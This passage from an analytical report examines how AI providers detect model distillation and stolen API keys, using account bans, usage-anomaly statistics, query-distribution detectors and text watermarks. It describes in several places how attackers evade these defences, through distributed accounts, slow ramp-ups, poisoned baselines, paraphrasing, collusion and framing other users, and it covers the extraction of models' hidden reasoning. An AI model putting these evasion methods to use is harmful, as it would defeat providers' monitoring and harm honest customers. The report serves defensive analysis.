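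One provider's traffic can reveal an attack on another, as it did in the Zhipu case. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's answers on hacking problems, but Anthropic's safeguards made the results poor. Zhipu then turned to another American laboratory's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic could therefore see that someone was distilling a competitor's model. The competitor received the requests but may not have known their purpose.

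Shared indicators also go out of date. Operators can easily replace proxies and email addresses, but their habits, such as a distinctive prompt template or a way of balancing traffic, probably last longer. These habits are harder to share because a company can't easily hand over example prompts without exposing innocent customers' text.

### Bans, blocks and a claimed cut of 90% or more

On November 20, 2026, OpenAI described its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), reports that OpenAI looks for connections between accounts, acts against whole groups at once, and now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to make distillers get less material, more slowly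 and at higher cost, and that it promises to disclose more campaigns soon.

Mass bans stop an operator from moving traffic to the surviving accounts. But the number of bans is a poor measure of success, because it would rise if detection improved, if abuse grew, or if the same operators kept opening new accounts. Just Security notes that when Anthropic bans accounts, operators replace them within hours. If each replacement lasted one day, an operator who never had more than about 1,430 accounts at a time could receive 10,000 bans a week. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it bans honest customers. Banning whole groups makes errors more harmful, because one mistaken link could cut off everyone in an innocent company.

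Anthropic reports the results of its countermeasures instead of bans. On October 12 it announced that new measures, including a two-stage classifier (software that sorts requests into suspicious and acceptable), had cut the amount of hidden reasoning that people harvest on its own platform by at least 90%, and in some cases by 99% or more. It puts the rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 for every million honest requests. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic acknowledged that some developers have to redesign their software and that customers pay for requests it blocks.

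The claim covers only hidden reasoning, and a campaign can still train a model on ordinary answers. It also covers only Anthropic's own platform, although the company has said that operators spread their traffic over other companies' clouds too. Some of the collection that ended on Anthropic's platform may have moved to those clouds or, as with Zhipu, to another developer's model.

The percentage also depends on how much harvesting Anthropic can detect. Suppose operators used to take 150 units of reasoning, of which Anthropic could detect 100. If the new measures cut the detectable part to five but left the other 50 units untouched, Anthropic would measure a 95% reduction, while the total would have fallen by only 63%, from 150 to 55.

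OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by running its own attacks, so that it knew how many there were and could count the ones its defences failed to stop. Six AI models acted as attackers, with only the information that an outside user would have. They obtained the reasoning behind an earlier answer in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test doesn't measure how well the defences would work against a method that none of the six attackers tried. It also shows the limits of the July bans, because more than half of the simulated attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September after shutting down the campaign.

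Anthropic tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts before it acts, instead of banning the accounts one at a time. This probably makes each ban more effective, but the operators keep their access during the investigation. When Anthropic suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, it can instead require the user to verify their identity, which takes less time and gives honest customers a way to keep their access.

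### Campaigns missing from the reports

Anthropic and the agencies have each published a list of companies that distilled Claude, and comparing the lists gives a rough idea of how many they missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If the first catch has *a* fish, the second has *b*, and *m* fish are in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.

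Anthropic's September report names seven companies, and the advisory names six. Five are on both lists: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. The capture-recapture method estimates the total number of companies from this overlap, as 7 × 6 / 5, or 8.4. The two lists together name eight, so almost none would be left undiscovered. But the method works only if the lists are independent, and Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. If the agencies copied some names from Anthropic, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. StepFun, which the advisory accuses of using several Claude models, is missing from Anthropic's list. Anthropic may have overlooked it or chosen not to name it.

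The method also can't estimate the number of smaller operators, whom nobody has tried to list. In one recent search, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many of these it already knew about.

Misuse can also go undetected when nobody stores a customer's requests, as under an arrangement Microsoft offers for sensitive data. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, partly through such an arrangement. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and researchers kept using Claude through partners whose traffic Anthropic doesn't store.

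A distiller may not need accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and relays that had saved their users' exchanges. The prompts came from real people who wanted the answers, so they wouldn't have looked like a distillation campaign, and the copying took place on someone else's server after Claude had replied. Anthropic probably learned of it because SenseTime used Claude to write the software that processed the records. If SenseTime had used another model for that, Anthropic's traffic might have contained no trace of the purchase.

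## Controlled tests of usage anomaly detectors

In a controlled test, researchers add the abuse to the traffic themselves, as OpenAI did with its simulated attacks, so they can count misses as well as false alarms. Detection rates near 100% are common in these tests, but they fall sharply when the traffic is more like what a provider receives. Much of the difficulty of detecting the theft of a single key can be explained by the arithmetic of a simple alarm rule.

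### An alarm rule for one key

A detector for one key needs a measurement, such as dollars spent per day, and a baseline, usually the mean and standard deviation of that measurement over a past period. The simplest rule raises an alarm on any day usage is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If authorized usage follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), this rule gives a false alarm about once every 741 days. But it takes 44 days on average to detect a theft that raises daily usage by one standard deviation, because it tests each day separately.

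The cumulative-sum rule, which factories have long used to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment, adds up small excesses from day to day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ)/σ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

Here xₜ is usage on day t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of authorized usage. The rule subtracts the allowance k every day so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. The running total S starts at zero and can't go below it, so a month of low usage can't offset the increase from a later theft.

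Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Suppose usage on five successive days is 1.5, 2.2, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. S rises to 1.0, 2.7, 3.1, 4.4 and 6.0, so it exceeds h and triggers the alarm on the fifth day, although no single day would have triggered the simpler rule.

With these settings, textbook tables give about 930 days between false alarms. The average delay is 10.4 days for a rise of one standard deviation, which adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to S on an average day, so S needs about ten days to reach 5. For a rise of two, the average delay is 4.0 days, because S grows by about 1.5 a day and passes 5 on the fourth day. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, gives 465 days between false alarms rather than 930 because its version also raises an alarm when the measurement drops. The chapter sets k to half the rise that the user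 wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation.

The tables describe an ideal case. SigmaXL, a statistics software company, points out that they assume the user knows the true mean and standard deviation and that the rise begins when monitoring starts.

### The same rule in two accounts

The Mexican start-up whose Gemini access was misused normally spent about $6 a day, but about $41,000 a day during the theft. Its usual daily variation isn't public, but S would have passed 5 on the first day even if the standard deviation was $7,000. If it was $6, the first day's spending was more than 6,800 standard deviations above the mean. A daily check would therefore have prevented about half of the loss, and an hourly check nearly all of it.

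The thief's usage at METR cost about $28,600 a day, but METR also runs large tests, and how quickly the rule detects the theft depends on how much the cost of those tests varies. METR hasn't published how much it varies, so the standard deviations below are hypothetical.

| Standard deviation of honest daily usage | Size of the theft, in standard deviations | Average delay | Stolen usage by then |
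|---|---|---|---|
| $14,300 | 2 | 4 days | $115,000 |
| $28,600 | 1 | 10 days | $297,000 |
| $57,200 | 0.5 | 38 days | $1.1 million |
| $114,400 | 0.25 | 142 days | $4.1 million |

With either of the two larger standard deviations, the rule would probably not have raised an alarm during the three weeks of the real theft.

Detection works less well when usage comes in bursts. Suppose an organization spends $5,000 on most days, but each day has a one-in-ten chance of a large run that brings the day's total to $155,000. The mean is $20,000 and the standard deviation is $45,000. False alarms would come about every 211 days instead of every 930, because a few large runs close together are enough to cause one. A theft of $28,600 a day would go unnoticed for about 27 days on average.

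The alarm would also come on the day of a large run, when staff would have an innocent explanation for the high usage. S could rise only on such a day. On a quiet day, honest and stolen usage together would be $33,600, which is less than the mean plus half a standard deviation, so S would fall.

The owner can detect theft much better by comparing usage with its own plans. If scheduled runs explained all but about $5,000 of the daily variation, the same theft would amount to nearly six standard deviations, and the rule would usually catch it within a day or two. METR's staff eventually found the theft in a similar way, when they realized the usage didn't match any evaluation. A provider can't make this comparison unless the customer shares its schedule.

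### False alarms across a million keys

One false alarm every 930 days is no burden for a single key owner, but a provider that applied the same rule to a million keys would get about 1,075 a day.

Because thieves are rare among customers, most alarms will be false even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose thieves are using 100 of a million keys, and a test with that rate catches 99% of the abused keys. It will flag 99 abused keys and about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so only 9% of the roughly 1,100 alarms will be real. An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each alarm would need about seven working weeks to review them all, and a test that runs daily will produce a new set of false alarms the next day.

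By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to about 9.7 would cut false alarms to a hundredth while less than doubling the average delay. A provider with a million keys would get about ten false alarms a day. Detection would take an average of about 20 days for a rise of one standard deviation and seven days for a rise of two. Alternatively, the provider could keep the lower threshold and automatically ask the key owner to confirm the usage, so that a false alarm causes little inconvenience.

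A false positive rate of 0.1% is ambitious but realistic for some purposes. Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract hidden reasoning has a lower rate, but those attempts are a much more specific target than the use of a stolen key, since the new user may ask for anything. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned some distillation accounts less than two hours after they began their attacks.

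### Comparing what customers ask

Other detectors examine prompts instead of spending. Researchers designed most of them to catch model extraction, which means copying a model by collecting its answers, as in distillation. PRADA (2019), an early detector for image-recognition services, measured how much each new query differed from earlier ones and raised an alarm when these differences formed an unusual pattern. In its original tests, it caught every attack without a false alarm. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that an attacker can defeat both PRADA and QUEEN, a detector from 2025, by spreading queries over many accounts that each look harmless.

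Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test a whole window of traffic at once, normally 1,500 queries from one account or many. A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares the window with a sample of past honest queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form, this is:

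MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the honest sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

The score is close to zero if the window and the sample contain the same mix of queries. It grows when the queries in the window resemble one another more than they resemble the honest ones. The detector averages this score over 20 honest samples. The method needs no examples of attacks, because Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing pairs of honest samples 1,000 times and taking the score that 95% of the pairs stayed below.

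The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, using four published extraction methods. One method generates medical questions, which they paired with medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Another puts reading-comprehension questions in a template. The other two draw on Wikipedia text, and their paired normal queries included film reviews and news stories. The researchers also adapted six other detectors, including PRADA, to the same data for comparison. The table shows the percentage of windows that each detector flagged.

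| Detector | No attack queries (false alarms) | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | All attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
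| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

MMD performed best overall. The Mahalanobis detector, which scores how far each query lies from the centre of the honest ones, caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD did, but it also flagged one honest window in seven. PRADA did even worse with its original procedure than with the adapted one. On text, the original procedure flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two.

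The false positive rate of 0.3% is well below the 5% or so expected from a threshold that 95% of honest comparisons stay below. This is probably because averaging over 20 samples makes the score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With only one sample, the rate was 5.3%. The 0.3% figure represents roughly six false alarms in about 2,100 honest windows, which reuse the same pools of queries, so it is too imprecise to establish whether the detector would meet a target such as 0.1%.

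The detector was much less sensitive on small windows. In a follow-up on five of the pairings, it caught 74.4% of the 1,500-query windows with 5% attack queries, but only 1.2% of the 100-query windows. Attackers could also hide somewhat better by choosing queries closer to normal ones. In one test, this lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%.

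The detector is more vulnerable to a contaminated baseline. When 5% of the supposedly honest queries in the baseline came from an attacker, the detector flagged 62.7% of the truly honest windows. It flagged almost none of the windows that contained 5% attack queries, because those now matched the baseline.

Liu and colleagues' approach might reveal a theft that spending totals hide, though they didn't test it on stolen keys. In the bursty account above, the thief's use would make up about 59% of average spending. If the thief's share of the queries were similar, it would be far above the level at which MMD detected every attack. The approach would work only if the thief's questions differed from the owner's, and an evaluator's questions change with every evaluation.

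### Tests with less tidy traffic

Honest windows in that study came from the same pools as the baseline, so they matched it by design, but real users change what they ask from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, kept WildChat conversations in their original weeks and treated each IP address as an account. The MMD test flagged 11.6% of the weeks without an attack, although its threshold was meant to allow 1%. It caught 60% of simulated campaigns that collected answers to generated maths problems. The set-up differs too much for a direct comparison with the 0.3%, but the gap suggests that a provider should expect many more false alarms than a test on shuffled data indicates.

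Detectors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns, which is unsurprising because Khilar gave every fraudulent account the same query volume as a typical honest one. Detectors that looked for correlated activity across accounts did far better, but the 50 fraudulent accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in each of those tests. When fraudulent accounts made up 2.5% or less, no detector combined good detection with an acceptable false positive rate.

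Legitimate testing was hard to tell from abuse. When honest users ran a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, they set off one of the detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as a copying campaign did. A customer that evaluates models, such as METR, could set off this alarm repeatedly.

Every detector that Khilar built was much less effective against campaigns that started slowly. In the last 17 weeks, which Khilar held out for a final test, the best detector caught 98% of campaigns that began abruptly but only 32% of those that grew gradually while it was still learning what was normal. The cumulative-sum rule has the same weakness if it keeps updating its mean, because the usage of a thief who starts small becomes part of the baseline. Providers can reduce the risk by keeping an older baseline alongside the current one.

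*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) is the only one of these studies to include stolen keys. A program simulated sessions for honest customers and eight kinds of abuser, and a classifier learned to tell them apart using features such as request volume, timing and shared devices. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 99.3% of abusive sessions, and 76.7% of its alarms were correct.

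That second figure depends on how common abuse is, and 3.2% of the test sessions were abusive. Lee considers one malicious request in 10,000 a cautious estimate for a real service, the same proportion as in the million-key example. If one session in 10,000 were abusive, only about 1% of the classifier's alarms would be correct. The classifier was also worse at recognizing stolen keys than at spotting abuse in general. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, it scored between 0.29 and 0.61 for stolen keys, depending on the rule it used to choose among the types.

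The simulation also made the task easier, because Lee decided how the abusers would behave and the classifier largely learned to recognize those patterns, which a real thief might not follow.

A provider that tests a detector on its own past cases can also underestimate it, because a real safety team's labels are late and partly wrong. When Lee replaced the true labels with labels like these, the same classifier appeared to catch only 37.9% of abuse. If nobody noticed a theft, the provider's records show it as honest use, and the test counts a correct flag as a false alarm. Public data can't solve this problem, because providers have good reasons not to release confirmed cases. Releasing them would reveal how much abuse got through, expose the providers to lawsuits and show attackers which behaviour to avoid.

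### Small thefts, new accounts and unread prompts

How much a thief can take unnoticed depends on the account. Suppose a thief uses $20 a day. In an account that normally spends $6 a day with a standard deviation of $6, this adds more than three standard deviations, and the cumulative-sum rule would catch it in two or three days. In the bursty account, it adds 0.0004 standard deviations, so the rule would raise alarms no sooner than it would without a thief.

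Examining prompts may also fail to reveal a thief who sends few requests. Someone who sends 30 requests a day would take 50 days to fill one of Liu and colleagues' standard windows alone, and those requests would be a tiny share of a busy customer's traffic. Khilar's study of queries left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, and a patient thief might use such an account. A separate study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), used the timing of requests to find linked accounts in traffic from a working AI service. Its method depends on programs switching between keys, so it can't find a thief who always uses the same key.

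Fraudulent accounts have no history of legitimate use to compare against. When a transfer station opens an account and uses it heavily from the first day, heavy use is normal for that account. The provider has to compare the account with other customers' accounts instead, and their usage varies enormously. None of these studies tested a lent login, whose borrower may behave much like the owner.

Privacy limits which methods a provider can use. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the raw text of prompts and measuring how far each one is from past harmless queries. A provider that doesn't store prompts can't run such a test, but it could still use the cumulative-sum rule on spending and timing data.

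Even when a provider is allowed to keep prompts, Liu and colleagues recommend limiting how long it keeps them. Short limits protect customers, but they also shorten the baseline. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days and a thief has used a key steadily for a month, every day of the record includes the stolen usage, so that usage looks normal.

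## Watermarks in outputs, and what they can trace

Usage detectors depend on records that the provider may not have kept, whereas an output watermark is part of the text itself. A basic watermark shows only that a particular model wrote the text. Researchers have since built versions that can also identify the account that received the text, and have found that a watermark can leave traces in other models trained on it.

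### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 50,000 or more, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to mark text by changing the scores just before the pick:

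1. The program puts the previous token and a secret key through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. It adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and starts again with new lists.

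The bonus has the most effect when many tokens would do equally well. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, a model that assigns every token the same probability would pick a green one about 71% of the time. But if the model assigns "Obama" a 99% probability after "Barack", and "Obama" is on the red list, it will still write "Obama" at least 93% of the time. The text stays sensible but carries almost no watermark at that point.

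To test a text, the provider recreates the lists from the key and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need to run the model. In unmarked text of T tokens, about γT should be green by chance. If the text has g green tokens, the test statistic is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would give. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, the green share of the vocabulary (γ) is 0.25, and 90 tokens are green. Chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1, so z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with a z above 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

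The watermark test detected 98.4% of about 500 watermarked texts, each 200 tokens long and generated by a small model with half the vocabulary green. The misses were mostly texts in which the model had little choice of words, often because it was repeating something from its training data. The test detected every text outside the quarter with the least choice.

### SynthID-Text and its use in Gemini

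Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, picks each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three rounds. The program draws eight candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities, possibly with repeats. A secret function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the candidates compete in pairs and the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

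A token from unmarked text scores 1 about half the time. When two different tokens meet in the first round, the winner scores 1 three times in four, because it scores 0 only if both do. The provider detects the mark by averaging the scores over a whole text. If the model assigns one token such a high probability that all eight candidates are the same, the tournament has no effect and that token provides no evidence.

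The secret scores change with the preceding words and favour no token in advance. Averaged over the possible scores, each token therefore keeps the probability the model gave it, which isn't true with a green-list bonus. To check whether users noticed a difference, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked version of the model and compared the ratings of about 20 million responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which chance could easily explain. This is strong evidence that a large provider can watermark text without annoying its customers. The experiment didn't measure how often Google could recognize the text after people had shortened it or mixed it with their own.

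After the test, Google put the watermark into its Gemini chatbots, and it has since extended the wider SynthID system, which also marks images, audio and video. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a portal for checking content and lists text among the content types SynthID covers. According to PPC Land, by May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, and OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs had adopted the system. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reports that selected partners, including Shutterstock and Canva, were trying an API that checks content automatically.

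These totals don't indicate how much text has a watermark. Google's documentation also doesn't make clear whether the company watermarks the text it sends through its API, which most stolen keys and transfer stations use. Watermarking only the chatbot's text would leave that traffic unmarked.

### Testing a text against a million accounts

Knowing that Gemini wrote a text does little to help Google find a stolen API key, because so many people use Gemini legitimately. The simplest way to trace the text to an account is to give every account its own watermark key. The provider then tests the text with each watermark key and picks the account with the strongest match.

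With many accounts, some will match by luck. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of z = 4, a provider that tested one unmarked text against a million accounts would match about 32 of them. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give the correction. If each test has a false positive rate of *p* and the provider has *M* accounts, the chance of at least one false match is:

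P(false match) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

Keeping this at 0.1% with a million accounts requires a *p* of about one in a billion, or a z of about 6. The text with 90 green tokens has a z of 6.5, so it appears to pass easily.

It only just passes, because z relies on the normal distribution, which approximates such rare events poorly. For 200 tokens, z reaches 6 at 87 green tokens. The exact binomial probability of 87 or more in unmarked text is about nine in a billion, so a provider that used this threshold would falsely match someone about 0.9% of the time, nine times as often as it intended. The threshold calculated from the exact binomial distribution is 90 green tokens.

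Real text makes the problem worse because it contains repetition. Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests on 256-token Wikipedia passages and found far more false positives than the z formula predicts. One passage about an insect, with a long run of repeated line breaks, got a score that unmarked text should reach only about once in 10²¹ tests, because each repetition counted as new evidence. The false positive rate matched the theory once they used the exact test and counted each combination of a token and the words before it only once, except in versions of the watermark that ignore the preceding words. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) also found that z scores of unmarked text don't quite follow the normal curve.

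The stricter threshold requires less than four times as much text for a million accounts as for one. If 45% of the tokens in marked text are green, the average text reaches a 0.1% false positive rate at 45 tokens for one account and at about 169 for a million. A provider that had already narrowed the suspects to 100 accounts, perhaps by linking their traffic, would need only about 85 tokens.

Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens. With the overall false positive rate held at 0.1%, the green-list method identified the right user for 73% of the texts. When they added users with no texts to bring the total to 10,000, the figure fell to 68%. If it kept falling at that rate with each tenfold increase in users, it would be a little under 60% for a million accounts. Nearly all the failures were texts that the test didn't flag, so when the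 method failed, the provider would usually get no name rather than a wrong one.

The correction must also account for the number of texts checked. A provider that checks 10,000 suspicious texts, each with a 0.1% chance of a false match, should expect about ten false matches even if none of the texts came from its model.

### Writing an account number into the text

Testing a million keys is slow, so most recent research uses multi-bit watermarks, which hide a number in the text. Twenty bits (zeros and ones) are enough to number a million accounts. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes how to build such a mark from any suitable basic watermark. The provider creates two secret keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. If the third bit of an account's number is 1, the provider marks part of that account's text with the "third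 bit is 1" key. Reading the number back takes 40 tests, one for each key. A short excerpt may be enough to show that the model wrote it but not to recover the whole number.

Other methods vary in how they spread the account number over the text. *SAEMark* (2025) summarizes one by Qu and colleagues, in which a secret function assigns each token to a segment of the number, whose value determines the green list. If each token carries one bit, a 200-token text has only about six tokens for each bit of a 32-bit number. The method in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) instead encodes every bit at every token, giving more weight during generation to bits that are still weak. It also provides a confidence estimate for each bit. If three of 20 bits are uncertain, the provider has narrowed about a million accounts to eight, and its other records may identify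 the right one.

The best reported results on texts of a few hundred tokens are good. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered the complete 32-bit number from 89.8% of 200-token texts, compared with 20.8% for an earlier method. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90.01% extraction accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens after paraphrasing. That figure is harder to interpret because it may be the share of individual bits recovered, which researchers often report. If each bit had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 32 would be right only about 3% of the time.

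Using more bits than necessary also protects innocent customers. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. If a provider assigned a million of them at random, a number read by mistake from unmarked text would belong to a real customer about once in 4,300 attempts. The stricter threshold for a million separate keys serves the same purpose.

### Accounts that pool their texts

Someone with several accounts can combine their outputs into one document. A transfer station can have the same effect, since it may send a customer's successive requests through different accounts. To address this, Cohen and colleagues adapted a technique from the film industry. A distributor sends each reviewer a copy of a film with a different pattern of tiny changes to the scenes. If several reviewers splice their copies together, a well-designed set of patterns still lets the distributor identify one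 of them.

Cohen and colleagues proved that their watermark can do the same for text. If no more than *c* users collude and the final document preserves enough of the model's output, the provider will identify at least one of them and, except with negligible probability, won't accuse anyone innocent. No method can guarantee finding more than one, because the group can always publish a single member's text unchanged. Unlike earlier proofs, this one also covers users who adjust their prompts based on the model's answers.

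The amount of text needed grows in proportion to *c*² log²(*c*) log(*n*), where *c* is the number of colluders and *n* is the number of users. Going from a thousand users to a million only doubles it. The number of colluders matters far more: going from two to four multiplies the requirement by 16, and going from two to 40 multiplies it by about 11,000. The guarantee is therefore useful for a few friends who write a report together, but probably not for a document assembled from dozens of accounts. But if the document contains a long, unbroken passage from one account, the provider can test that passage separately.

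Many practical schemes have no such proof, and their account numbers can be misleading. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) found that people who control several accounts can make some multi-bit watermarks identify a user of their choice. A provider that bans whoever the watermark identifies could therefore punish a framed customer. *PURA* (2026), which presents another multi-bit method, warns against automatic enforcement or punishment based on a watermark alone. It also recommends that the hidden number contain no personal information by default.

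### What a watermark adds to the provider's logs

A provider that stores every answer has little need of a watermark for text that appears unchanged, because it can search its records for the passage and find the account, time and prompt. But Dathathri and colleagues point out that keeping all that text raises privacy concerns, and some customers have arrangements under which the provider stores nothing. With a watermark, the provider could trace a text after deleting the conversation, as long as it kept its secret keys and a list of which number belongs to which account.

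A watermark that contains an account number can link a text to an account, but an outsider who reads the number can't use it without the provider's cooperation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) goes too far in arguing that a watermark can show at best which model produced a text, because accounts exist only in the provider's own records.

A watermark could help expose a transfer station whose traffic the provider doesn't store. An investigator could buy access, ask for several long essays and give them to the provider, which would read the account numbers from the watermarks. The provider could then look for other accounts with the same payment details or internet addresses. If the essays had no watermark, the station might be answering from a cheaper model.

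The number in the watermark identifies a different party depending on how the access leaked. If someone stole a key, the number identifies the victim's account, because the provider generated the text for that account. This is still useful, since the victim can say that the text isn't theirs and cancel the key. If someone borrowed a login, the number identifies the contractor who lent it, who may claim to have written the text. If the account is fraudulent, the number leads to a false name. The number doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt in any of these cases.

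The larger limitation is that a watermark can't reveal misuse until someone finds the text and tests it. The thief who used METR's key for three weeks could have generated marked text the whole time without causing any alarm. If someone asks how to carry out an attack and never publishes the answer, nobody else has any text to test. Even when the text is public, whoever finds it has to suspect where it came from and send it to a provider that can check. A text watermark therefore can't give the developer a predictable dwell time, since it might expose a spam campaign within a day but never expose private misuse.

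Output watermarking also fails when someone runs a stolen copy of the model. SynthID-Text and green-list watermarks change how the software running the model picks each token, and the weights don't contain that step. Whoever runs the copy can use ordinary software that leaves it out, so developers who want to recognize a copied model need a mark in the weights.

### Short texts, code and rewriting

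Short texts contain too few tokens for a watermark to provide reliable evidence. *Look It Up* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test multi-bit watermarks on about 200 tokens, so there is little evidence of how well they work on product reviews, comments and social media posts, which are usually shorter. Many phishing messages would also be shorter than that.

Code is difficult for a different reason. Once a programmer has opened a loop, the rules of the language largely determine the next few tokens, and changing them could break the program. If only 30% of the tokens in marked code were green, compared with 45% in marked prose, code would need about 2,700 tokens on average to reach a z of 6, while prose would need 169. Someone who uses leaked access to write malicious software is therefore harder to trace than someone who uses it to write essays. Dathathri and colleagues observe that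 more capable models tend to be more certain of the next token, so the problem may grow.

Editing weakens a watermark too. Fernandez and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens at random and measured how many marked texts they could still detect at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Detection fell from 77% to 30% when each green list depended only on the previous token, and from 76% to 3% when it depended on the previous four. The longer window is more fragile because replacing one token also disturbs the green lists for the next four. At this replacement rate, a token and the four before it all survive only about 17% of the time, compared with 49% for a token and the one before it.

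Newer watermarks survive light editing better. Park and colleagues still recovered 86.0% of the 16-bit numbers embedded in 200-token texts after replacing 10% of the tokens, compared with 30.7% for the earlier method. Paraphrasing with another model generally removes more of the watermark, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the text came from another source.

### Traces in models trained on marked text

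A company that distills another developer's model may never publish the answers it collects, but it usually releases the model it trains on them. Researchers call the copied model the teacher and the new one the student. A student trained on a teacher's watermarked text can pick up a faint trace of the watermark, which researchers call *radioactivity*.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 with a green-list watermark to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They then trained an earlier Llama model on data sets of the same size, in which the share of watermarked text ranged from none to all. The watermarked text made little difference to the trained model's scores on standard tests.

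The usual watermark test works poorly on the student's output because the student learns to prefer green tokens only after word sequences it saw in training, so most of its output contains no trace. Sander and colleagues therefore look where the trace is most likely to be. If they have the student's weights, they feed it watermarked text from the teacher and check at each position whether its prediction for the next token is green. If they can only query the student, they give it prompts like those used in training and score only the tokens that follow sequences common in the teacher's text.

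The result is a p-value, the chance that a model with no marked training data would score at least as high. The table shows how much of the training data had to be marked for a convincing result.

| What the teacher's owner has | Share of marked training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Student's weights, and a record of the outputs it was trained on | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Queries only, and a record of the outputs | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
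| Student's weights, no record | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Queries only, no record | About 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

Logs therefore make the test far more sensitive. In the best case, the owner has both the student's weights and the logs, and can detect the training without a watermark, because a model assigns unusually high probability to text it was trained on. The watermark matters most when the distiller has hidden behind thousands of accounts and the owner doesn't know which outputs it took. Querying the student is also practical, since the researchers needed only around 10,000 queries.

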